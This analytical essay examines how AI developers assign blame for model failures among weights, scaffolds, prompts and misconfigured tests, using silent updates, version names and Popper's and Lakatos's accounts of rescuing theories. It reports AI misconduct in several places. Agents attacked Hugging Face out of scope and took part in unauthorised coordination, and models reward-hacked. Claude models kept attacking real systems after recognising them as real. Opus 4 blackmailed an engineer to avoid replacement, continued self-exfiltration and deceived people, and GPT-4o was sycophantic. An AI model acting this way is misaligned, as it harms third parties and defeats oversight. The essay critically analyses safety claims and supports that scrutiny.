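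A hundredfold drop would mean that a model's surroundings matter a great deal. But OpenAI changed the scaffold and the prompt together, so the figure doesn't separate their effects, and "can drop" may describe the best case rather than the average. The published accounts also don't include a starting rate. If half the agents misbehaved before, that reduction would leave 0.5%, or 100 agents in a test with 20,000, and METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands. Even a few could matter, since the main message board grew out of one agent's request for help. METR did not check OpenAI's figure because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the agreed scope of its investigation, but it thought the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the actions.

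OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns of misalignment: reward hacking (earning a high score in an unintended way), persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and taking on goals from other agents. OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe off-limits parts of the environment had become more common as training went on, as had the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication. Some of this behaviour had earned the model rewards, which made the model more likely to repeat it. A tendency learned this way is in the weights, so it is present in any setup that uses them.

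Missing information doesn't explain the agents' behaviour either. METR reports that the instructions clearly allowed agents to use only the specified flaw, and that agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% took part in the attack. A few refused, and one wrote that the others' actions were clearly unethical.

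Much of the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face was not new, although the attack itself may have been what OpenAI calls an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of events. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May. OpenAI cleared the first message board in early July without realising what it was, and the agents built another within days.

Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that had its normal safety training, reproduced part of the attack and copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. So OpenAI can't fairly say that only a research model was involved, though it can fairly say that customers' copies of Sol run behind filters.

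OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found six runs in which a Claude model entered real systems. Irregular, an outside firm that builds such tests, had supplied the environments. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about had left the connection open.

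The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs and carried on each time. Mythos 5 noted early in its reasoning that if the internet were real, its plan would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

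Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but that rate is misleading for judging the models because most runs may never have brought a model into contact with a real system. Testing whether a model stops when it discovers that a target is real requires counting only the runs in which it made that discovery. Opus 4.7 failed in all four such runs, but they used the same scenario, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

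In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though it conceded that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour. In its later, harsher alignment assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The reassuring June audit of Mythos 5 may have been accurate for the situations Anthropic tried, but it was a poor guide to how the model behaved in these incidents.

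### Comparing models in one setup

Each of Anthropic's models faced a different scenario, and the company warns that the incidents are not a controlled comparison. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 come closer to one. The Institute counted 19 unauthorized actions, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

A misconfiguration can't explain these, because the Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, again with its cyber filters off, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After this incident and its own, Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

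As with the price-fixing in the vending-machine simulation, conditions that both models share can't explain why one oversteps more often. Some of the difference must come from the models, or from differences in their filters or inference stack. The shared setup may still have contributed to the unsanctioned actions, since both models took them. The models might also rank differently in another setup. Opus 4.6's large lead over Llama on sycophancy nearly vanished when Gringras put both into a map-reduce scaffold. A model can also look well behaved because it lacks the skill to overstep or gives up sooner.

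Before any of this, a reader needs to know how many runs each model had. The following splits are invented, and they assume that the Institute tested only these two models:

| Runs by Mythos 5 and by Sol | Actions per run, Mythos 5 | Actions per run, Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 61 and 61 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 109 and 13 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 30 and 92 | 0.57 | 0.02 |

If Mythos 5 and Sol had equal numbers of runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions at more than eight times Sol's rate. If Mythos 5 had 109 of the runs, the two rates were almost identical. If it had only 30, the gap was even wider than with an equal split.

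Comparing 17 actions with 2 would overstate the evidence even if both models had the same number of runs, because the actions came in clusters. A model that has overstepped once in a run may well do so again, so it is safer to count the runs in which it overstepped. Sol's two actions came from either one run or two, so Mythos 5's came from nine or eight, respectively. If each model had 61 runs and both were equally inclined to overstep, a split at least as lopsided as nine to one would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so it would be fairly good evidence of a difference between the models. A split at least as lopsided as eight to two would occur about 9% of the time and would be suggestive at best.

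METR's figures for the Hugging Face attack have the same limitation. About 95% of the agents involved ran the research model and about 5% ran Sol, but these shares don't show how likely each model was to take part. If Sol also ran 5% of all the agents OpenAI launched, the two models were equally likely to do so. The comparison also depends on each agent's reasoning budget, because OpenAI found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to end up on the message board.

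### Whether a misconfigured test excuses the model

Anthropic's defence of Claude in July amounts to this argument:

1. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no way out to the internet.
2. Inside a simulation, attacking the targets was the assigned task and would harm nobody.
3. The prompt was wrong because of a mistake by the people who set up the test.
4. It is fair to judge a model by what it did in the light of what it had good reason to believe.
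5. So the fault lies mainly in the setup.

Anthropic points out that practice targets often contain realistic details, so a realistic target does not prove that anything has gone wrong. The argument is therefore plausible for the early part of each run. To excuse a whole run, though, Anthropic has to assume that the model's belief stayed reasonable as evidence against it came in, and that the model would have stopped had it known the truth. The research model did stop, but Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and continued. In two of its runs, it did so on the theory that the real company must be part of the exercise.

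OpenAI can't use most of this argument. Nobody had told its agents that Hugging Face was part of the test, and they had to break through a barrier to reach it. OpenAI can blame the impossible tasks for giving the agents a motive to cheat, but a model that cheats whenever it can't succeed honestly has a fault that will show up in other work.

Anthropic also writes that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what Claude did. If so, a safety claim about those products could still be true. But the safeguards have no bearing on whether the weights behaved well, and the claim assumes that whoever runs the model has them switched on.

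The opposing view is that a safety claim should cover behaviour under misconfiguration because misconfiguration is so common. Replit separated its development and production databases only after the damage was done, and PocketOS's agent had access to live systems. Anthropic and a specialist contractor left a connection open without noticing. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months. If experts make such mistakes, a hospital's IT department will too. A claim that holds only for correct setups does not cover some of the situations in which caution matters most.

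The letter also objects to the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 correctly identified what its action would mean in the real world, then produced arguments against that conclusion. The prompt introduced the false belief, but the model's own reasoning maintained it. This directly challenges step 4, because the year on a computer's clock is not a good reason to think the computer is fake.

How good the reason has to be depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that the target is real, and suppose that attacking a real company is 1,000 times as bad as solving the exercise is good. Carrying on is then worthwhile only if

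(1 − p) × 1 > p × 1,000

which means that p must be below about 0.1%. By this standard "probably a simulation" is nowhere near enough, and the model should have stopped or asked long before it was sure that the target was real. Someone who thinks the harm only ten times as bad as the exercise is good would let it carry on up to a probability of about 9%.

People who want safety claims to cover misconfiguration have to assume that a developer could foresee the mistake and that the model had some way of noticing it. If nothing indicates that a system is real, better training couldn't prevent a model from attacking it, short of making the model refuse the exercise altogether. They must also assume that developers can train a model to be cautious enough without ruining it for legitimate work. If a model stopped at every realistic target, testers would underestimate its abilities, and companies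 that wanted to test their own defences couldn't use it.

Testers could settle part of the dispute by putting the same weights in a sealed copy of the internet, varying what the prompt says about it and how strong the signs are that it is real, and recording when the model stops. The setup would be mostly to blame if an accurate prompt removed nearly all of the bad behaviour, and the weights would be mostly to blame if the model carried on after clear signs that its targets were real. Anthropic first described the incidents mainly as failures of the setup. It has since added a similar test to its pre-release checks, a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, so it now tests for this behaviour as a property of the model.

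Such experiments can show that a tendency is in the weights but not how it got there. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that independent investigators also ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR's remit at OpenAI did not include those questions, so the evidence that training reinforced the agents' behaviour comes from OpenAI alone. That evidence is easier to believe than the hundredfold improvement from OpenAI's production safeguards, because it counts against the company's own model.

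## Superseded snapshots and silent updates

A company can also respond to a reported failure by saying it happened in a version that was never public or has since been replaced. To check this, an outsider needs to know which weights produced the failure, which weights the product uses now and what else has changed since, but usually has only a model or product name.

### What a version name covers

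Suppose a developer offers snapshot A to hospitals under these invented names:

- carebot-2026-03-01 is a pinned version. The developer promises that this name will always lead to the same weights.
- carebot-latest is an alias. It leads to whichever version the developer currently prefers, and the developer can redirect it at any time.
- CareBot is a product name. It covers the whole app, including the system prompt, filters and scaffold, whatever weights are inside.

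A hospital that requests the pinned version keeps snapshot A until the developer retires it, but one that requests the alias may get snapshot B tomorrow without anyone there changing the software. If the developer says nothing about the switch, it is a silent update, meaning an unannounced change to any part of a product that keeps its name.

API providers typically offer pinned versions, "signaling to users that a given endpoint will serve a consistent model", according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). An endpoint is the address to which software sends requests for a particular model. Anthropic's policy on version numbers covers only the weights, so it did not help customers during the inference fault of August 2025.

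Product names are much less precise. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and gave it five major updates over the following year. Each update included new post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers, so the name covered at least six sets of weights.

Safety scores can go out of date in the same way. In its system card for the reasoning model o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) warns that its figures for GPT-4o come from the latest version and may differ from those it published at launch. OpenAI had deliberately changed one behaviour since its previous card, training GPT-4o to follow system messages over developers' messages, and developers' messages over users'. Anyone who looked up GPT-4o's older score for this behaviour would have found a result for different weights from those now called GPT-4o.

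### Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to examine an early snapshot. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when asked follow-up questions. In some tests it fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself or tried to write self-propagating worms, though Apollo thought none of these attempts would have worked in practice. Anthropic printed Apollo's conclusion in its system card: "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

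Anthropic agreed that the findings largely matched its own observations. It attributed them mostly to early snapshots obeying harmful system prompts. One snapshot, told to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, went looking for weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts, and restored it. It didn't think the omission was the sole cause, so it also made several other changes to the training.

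Anthropic also noted that Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" in most tests, never used an ordinary system prompt, and included details that looked artificial, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co." These are fair reasons to doubt that the snapshot would have deceived ordinary users as often. But they don't explain why it deceived so much more than Claude Sonnet 3.7 did, an increase Anthropic called highly concerning.

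Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final weights of the model it released. It judged from similar scenarios in its own automated audit that the final model's behaviour was "now roughly in line with other deployed models". There is fairly good evidence that it had fixed the main fault. When Anthropic gave early snapshots a system prompt for a medical app that sold sham treatments, they complied in almost every case, while the final model complied at the much lower rate of earlier Claude models.

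Other results in the same card fit less well with "roughly in line". In one scenario, Opus 4 learned from emails that a new system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs even when the emails said the replacement shared its values, and it did so more often than previous models. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that blackmail was the only way to avoid replacement, and it calls such extreme actions rare and hard to elicit. Anthropic also found that when the model believed it had already started copying itself off the company's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic added training against this only very late, so the behaviour was "still largely present in the final model". Neither scenario was Apollo's, but both are similar enough to Apollo's tests to make rerunning those tests worthwhile.

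A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* liked the card overall and thought companies that admit no risks were far worse, but found it strange that Anthropic hired Apollo, received its advice and then did not hire it again for the final model. I would put the case more strongly, because a glaring fault can hide subtler ones.

If a snapshot obeys almost any harmful system prompt, testers can't easily tell whether it would also deceive people without one. They can find out only by testing again after developers fix this obedience.

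In Anthropic's defence, Apollo had also judged that the early snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause catastrophic harm when it schemed, so an undetected fault would have had limited consequences in 2025. But that finding and Apollo's warning came from the same tests of the same snapshot, so anyone who dismisses the warning because the weights have since changed can't rely on the finding either.

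A result on an early snapshot, good or bad, doesn't count towards a claim about the product unless there is evidence that the two sets of weights are the same in the respect that matters. A developer can still be cautious and count an early snapshot's dangerous skill against the product until someone shows that the skill has gone. Anthropic took this approach when deciding how strong its safeguards against weapons misuse should be, compiling the scores that any snapshot of Opus 4 had achieved, not only those of the final model.

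### OpenAI's near-final checkpoints

In April 2025, OpenAI faced a complaint that it was relying on good test results from weights it didn't release. The Financial Times reported that testers now had days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints (snapshots) that the company keeps developing. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that OpenAI defended its automated tools and its testing of "near final" models.

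In the o3-mini card from that January, for example, some results come from a near-final checkpoint instead of the launched one. Outside red-teamers, people who try to provoke harmful answers, used the near-final checkpoint. So did the people in two persuasion tests and the participants in a public jailbreaking contest, whose attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time on average. OpenAI ran all its other evaluations on the launched checkpoint. It says the two checkpoints share a base model and differ by small incremental improvements in post-training, and it determined that its risk recommendations based on the earlier results remained valid.

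Whether it is reasonable to apply the near-final checkpoint's results to the final one depends on the property tested. A model gets most of its knowledge from the base model, which hadn't changed, so a test of the near-final checkpoint's knowledge of viruses should carry over well. But refusals come largely from post-training, which had changed. Red-teaming and jailbreaking contests test refusals, so the claim that the checkpoints are "nearly identical" needs the most support for these results. OpenAI could provide it by running the same jailbreaks on both checkpoints and publishing the two success rates.

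Even for the launched checkpoint, OpenAI writes that performance in production may vary with "system updates, final parameters, system prompt, and other factors". Those factors cover nearly every component of a product, so the card's scores are evidence about a reference configuration and don't guarantee how ChatGPT will perform.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is more specific about which snapshots the company tested. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a passage on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Anthropic looked for it in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot and other material. Naming the snapshots helps, but pooling them makes the result less informative about the final one. If 250 of the transcripts came from the final snapshot and none contained sandbagging, that snapshot's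 true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. If all 1,000 came from it, the upper limit would be 0.3%.

Outside testers often see only early versions of a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving them early checkpoints before deployment, a practice the company began with GPT-4. It also includes contract extracts, under which testers need OpenAI's written approval to publish and must treat the outputs of any non-public model, version or snapshot as confidential. A snapshot that OpenAI replaces before launch never becomes public, so a tester who found a serious fault in it would still need permission to disclose the fault after launch. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers have published their reports. Even so, the public relies on the developer for both the bad result and evidence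 that the fault was fixed.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In late April 2025 OpenAI changed the weights behind GPT-4o, and ChatGPT became markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI treated this as a possible safety problem because it could affect users' mental health and encourage emotional reliance. According to the company's first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

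Within a week, the same name covered several different configurations:

| Date in 2025 | What people got as GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | The earlier weights |
| 24–25 April | The earlier or the new weights, as the rollout proceeded |
| 25–27 April | The new weights |
| From late on 27 April | The new weights with a revised system prompt |
| From 28 April, for about 24 hours | The new or the earlier weights, as the rollback proceeded |
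| After the rollback | The earlier weights |

OpenAI hadn't announced the update, because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they focused on harm by malicious users, and no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

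The fault was mainly in the weights. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Factors outside the weights also affected the behavior. The emergency change to the system prompt reduced much of the sycophancy, and ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made it worse.

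By the end of April, OpenAI could truthfully say that GPT-4o no longer flattered users dangerously, but a claim that ChatGPT had avoided such flattery throughout April would still be false. The failure wouldn't refute a claim about the earlier weights, which OpenAI had restored. A claim about "GPT-4o" could refer to the product throughout April or to those earlier weights.

The episode also weakens the argument that safety results carry over between "nearly identical" checkpoints. OpenAI's staff expected a minor change, and most of their measurements supported that expectation. The company later promised to announce even subtle updates, explain their known limitations and treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch.

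### Three changes to Claude Code

A year later, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for weeks that it had got worse. On 23 April 2026 the company explained why in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This was a matter of quality, not safety, but it is an unusually well-documented case of a product changing around the same weights:

| In effect in 2026 | Change | Models affected |
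|---|---|---|
| 4 March – 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March – 10 April | A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 16 – 20 April | A system prompt instruction to write less | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. It told users about the change in the product, so it wasn't silent, but most people kept the new default.

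The bug came from an attempt to save time and money. If a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the scaffold was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once. Instead, it deleted it on every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd uses of tools.

The instruction to write less limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing a decline. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the system prompt to see what each line did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

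A drop of that size is easy to miss. If it means three percentage points and the model normally solves 80% of tasks, an evaluation needs roughly 1,400 tasks for each version of the prompt to distinguish the difference from chance.

Other factors also kept Anthropic from noticing the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation. The bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and it was not caught by code reviews or automated tests. Many employees were not using the public version of Claude Code. Even when staff tested public versions, an unrelated change to how the program displayed the model's reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. Staff took more than a week to find the cause.

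People who used the same models directly through the API were unaffected, so a test of Opus 4.6 there would have shown nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting worse results. Changes like these could also affect safety. For example, a word limit might lead an assistant to leave out a warning about a dose. Anthropic's report gives no sign that anyone tested for such effects. The company now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

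### How outsiders detect a change

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) drew wide attention to the problem in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*. They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions and found large differences, including in how accurately GPT-4 identified prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The original test contained only primes, so a model that switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime" would appear to lose the ability to identify primes, even if it never had it.

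The objection matters more for claims about what a model cannot do than for claims about what it tends to do. If a chatbot starts recommending adult doses to parents asking about small children, an earlier claim about how often it does so is probably no longer accurate, whether or not the model can still give the right dose.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked a more basic question: does an API produce the same distribution of answers as a set of reference weights? Their test works like this:

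1. Choose some prompts. In their simulations they used 25 openings of Wikipedia passages for the model to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the reference weights and ten from the API, with the same settings.
3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
4. Calculate the average match among reference answers, plus the average match among API answers, minus twice the average match between the two groups. If both come from the same distribution, the result should be close to zero.
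5. Shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and repeat the calculation. If few shuffles produce a result as large as the real one, the API probably differs from the reference.

For example, suppose the reference weights produce "give five millilitres" and "give five drops", while the API produces "give ten millilitres" and "give ten drops", and each word is one token. The two answers within each group match in two positions, and answers from different groups match in 1.5 positions on average. The result is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1, which suggests a difference. But there are only three ways to divide four answers into two pairs, and two of them give a result of 1. The p-value is therefore 2/3. Four answers are too few to establish a difference, so the test needs a few hundred.

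With 250 answers from each side, the test had a median power of 77.4% against alterations such as compression and watermarking, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. It could also detect a model that Gao and colleagues had fine-tuned only on code, even though the test used Wikipedia text. Training on one kind of task evidently changes answers on others, which is another reason not to assume that a small update leaves safety behaviour unchanged.

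Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. At the 5% significance level they used in their simulations, the test would flag only one or two by chance. Some endpoints were further from the released weights than a completely different model would have been. The other 20 passed, but the test misses a quarter of typical alterations, so passing doesn't prove that they were unchanged.

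Each of these audits cost less than a dollar, but checking many services every hour would still be expensive. Chauvin and colleagues found a far cheaper method for APIs that return log probabilities, the scores used to select the next token. They send a single letter, "x", ask for one token in reply, and compare the average scores at different times. The scores fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because other customers' requests on the same machine affect the calculation, so this method also needs a shuffling test.

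They compared three methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. The second column gives the chance that a method ranks an altered model as more different from the original than another sample from the original itself, where 0.5 would be guessing:

| Method | Ability to detect changes | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
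| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | $146 |

The alterations were deliberately tiny, some as small as one step of fine-tuning, so the last row doesn't show that the older test is poor at detecting large ones.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at the provider Fireworks and 11 across 71 endpoints at Chutes, which are rates of 2.2 and 0.8 per endpoint per year. The method doesn't identify which component changed. New weights, a different system prompt and a new type of chip can all trigger it, and none of these necessarily makes the answers less safe.

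*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports that only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, supplied log probabilities. Its method instead searches for prompts on which even a tiny change to a model can greatly alter the output. The prompt in the earlier example of a compressed model, where "5" and "10" were nearly tied, would work well. The method needs only the model's ordinary answers and costs about a thirtieth as much as alternatives.

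Zhu and colleagues proposed another test, summarised in *DiFR* (2025), which checks how the tokens an API chooses rank in the probabilities that a trusted copy of the model assigns. If the API runs the same model, high and low ranks should turn up equally often. The auditor needs a copy of the weights, so outsiders can't use this test to check a closed model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses the related problem of relays, intermediaries that pass customers' requests on to a model.

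All these tools examine APIs, so they would have missed the Claude Code changes, which left the API the same. They are also little help to someone who has only a chat window.

### Failures that nobody can reproduce

When a user reports an unsafe answer, a company may ask the same question, get a safe answer and conclude that nothing is wrong. If the failure is rare, that safe answer is weak evidence, even if the product hasn't changed. If a chatbot states an unsafe dose in 1 answer out of 1,000, there is a 61% chance that 500 attempts will all be safe (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61).

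If the product has changed, further attempts to reproduce a failure may reveal nothing about the original. Someone who tried on 12 April 2026 to reproduce a Claude Code complaint from 5 April would have found none of the three faults, because Anthropic had undone two and hadn't yet introduced the third. Outsiders can't recreate the effects of Claude Fable 5's original hidden safeguard either. The complaints about Claude Code were real, but even Anthropic, with full access to its own code, couldn't reproduce them at first.

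The developer may be able to restore the old weights, prompt and scaffold and ask the same question again. A customer can't, but can save answers in advance for later comparison. Gao and colleagues point out that the reference sample in their test can come from the same API at an earlier date. If a nurse reports that the service gave a dangerous dose in April, a hospital that saved a few hundred answers in March could compare them with answers from May. A clear difference would show that the service had changed at some point, and that safe answers in May are poor evidence about April. If the test found no difference and thousands of repeats of the nurse's question all got safe answers, the hospital would have more reason to suspect a very rare event or a mistake in the nurse's report.

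## When moving the blame to another component is justified

Suppose the hospital's saved answers show that the service changed between March and May. The developer may reply that an old system prompt caused the dangerous dose and that its safety claim about the weights still holds. Whether the hospital should accept this depends partly on how much the claim originally covered.

### Wide claims and narrow claims

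A developer that claims its weights give safe doses in every configuration is almost certainly wrong. If customers run the weights in 1,000 configurations, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a fault that leads to unsafe doses, the chance that none has such a fault is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Many of the faults will have little to do with the weights, so the failure that refutes the claim may provide no information about the weights.

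By contrast, a claim about only the configuration the developer tested doesn't cover the hospital's chatbot once the hospital writes its own system prompt, so no dose the chatbot gives can count against the claim. The claim can stay true for years, but the hospital can learn very little from it about what its patients will read.

In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper calls the possible observations that would contradict a theory its potential falsifiers, and he points out that to assert a theory is to make a claim only about these. An unsafe dose in any product would contradict the wide claim, but only an unsafe dose in one particular configuration would contradict the narrow claim, which therefore doesn't cover any other configuration.

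A developer can get the benefits of both a wide and a narrow claim by publishing one that sounds wide and then defending it as narrow, usually by blaming another component. An honest developer also blames another component when that component was at fault, so the hospital needs a way to tell these cases apart.

### Popper's rules for rescuing a theory

Popper was arguing with the conventionalists, who regarded the laws of nature as human conventions that no observation could overturn. He conceded that logic alone could not defeat them, because there is always some way to reconcile a theory with the facts. He therefore proposed rules of conduct for scientists. His four examples of rescue all have counterparts in disputes about AI products:

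| Way to rescue a theory | Counterpart after an unsafe dose | Popper's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add an auxiliary hypothesis | "The search tool returned an adult dose" | Accept it only if the theory now rules out more than before |
| Change a definition | "By 'the model' we meant the bare weights" | Treat the result as a new theory and examine it afresh |
| Doubt the experimenter | "The transcript is unreliable" | Accept a repeatable experiment or answer it with another one |
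| Doubt the theorist | "Further analysis will show that the claim holds" | Disregard the promise until someone produces the analysis |

Popper's example of a good auxiliary hypothesis was Pauli's exclusion principle, by which no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state. His example of a bad one was the hypothesis that moving bodies contract by exactly the amount needed to explain a puzzling experiment on the speed of light. He thought this hypothesis had no testable consequences of its own.

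Karl Popper allowed scientists to dismiss a single unrepeatable measurement as an error, and counted a theory as falsified only when someone had found a reproducible effect that contradicted it. Applying this rule to chatbots needs some care, because a fault that appears in 1 answer out of 1,000 is reproducible as a rate, even if nobody can produce it on demand.

### Monsters and exceptions

The most detailed account of rescue by definition comes from mathematics. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, imagines a classroom discussing a conjecture about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then

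V − E + F = 2

For a cube, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pupil called Alpha describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, for which the sum is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another pupil, Delta, answers that this is a monster, not a polyhedron. He now defines a polyhedron as a surface, which makes Alpha's example two polyhedra.

Alpha joins two triangular pyramids along one edge, making a single surface for which V − E + F (vertices minus edges plus faces) is 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Delta adds a rule that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. Later a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and Delta adds another condition. Lakatos calls this method monster-barring. Alpha suggests that Delta might as well define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would settle the dispute for ever.

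A developer could defend the claim "these weights give safe doses in any properly configured product" by changing what counts as properly configured after each failure. When one hospital's chatbot gives a child an adult dose, the developer says that a proper configuration includes a medical system prompt. When a second hospital's chatbot has that prompt and a web search tool and still gives an unsafe dose, the developer says that a proper configuration has no web search. If "properly configured" ends up meaning "configured so that the doses are safe", the claim is true of any weights.

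In Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, a pupil called Beta, unlike Delta, responds to the same counterexamples by admitting that the original conjecture is false. He then looks for a narrower version that is true. At first he excludes hollows, tunnels and double structures as they turn up. When the teacher objects that he can't know he has found every exception, Beta restricts the conjecture to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The teacher prefers this approach to Delta's, but warns that the new claim might exclude many solids that obey the equation and still include some that don't.

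Delta and Beta could end up with the same restricted theorem, but Beta acknowledges that the first version failed, while Delta claims he meant the second one all along.

### Neptune and Vulcan

A developer that blames a search tool is usually making a factual claim, as Leverrier was when he proposed the planets Neptune and Vulcan. Only Neptune existed, but both proposals were reasonable because astronomers could check them. Someone who blames an auxiliary assumption and gets a bad result needs a better explanation or should begin to doubt the theory, but the result doesn't show that blaming the assumption was wrong.

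In a paper in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, Lakatos described how moving the blame can go wrong. An imaginary physicist finds that a planet has strayed from the path Newton's theory predicts and proposes that an unknown planet is disturbing it. Astronomers build a bigger telescope but see nothing. The physicist suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the unknown planet, but a satellite finds no cloud. He then suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Any of these proposals could have led to a discovery, but none did, and the failures were never counted against Newton's theory.

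Lakatos concluded that one should judge a series of theories rather than a single one, where each theory modifies the one before it to deal with some awkward result. The series is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts a fact that its predecessor gave no reason to expect. It is empirically progressive if some of these predictions come true. Lakatos calls a series that fails either condition degenerating. The Neptune hypothesis met both conditions, but the Vulcan hypothesis met only the first.

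Lakatos also held that scientists should not count a theory as falsified until they have a better one. In the same paper in Lakatos and Musgrave, he notes that scientists accepted Mercury's orbit as an anomaly 85 years before they accepted it as a refutation of Newton. Physicists could wait because Newton's theory remained extremely useful and the anomaly harmed nobody. His demand for new predictions applies to AI products much better than this patience does, because a hospital can't wait for a better theory of language models before it stops relying on a claim about doses.

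### Whether something else can always take the blame

Duhem pointed out that an experiment tests a group of assumptions together. Grünbaum (1959) argued in *The Duhemian Argument* that this doesn't guarantee a way to save a hypothesis by blaming another assumption, which for a developer would mean blaming another component. Saving a hypothesis, H, after an unexpected observation, O, requires a revised set of auxiliary assumptions, R, such that H and R together imply O. Logic alone doesn't ensure that a non-trivial R exists, Grünbaum argued, so anyone who relies on one has to show that it exists in the particular case.

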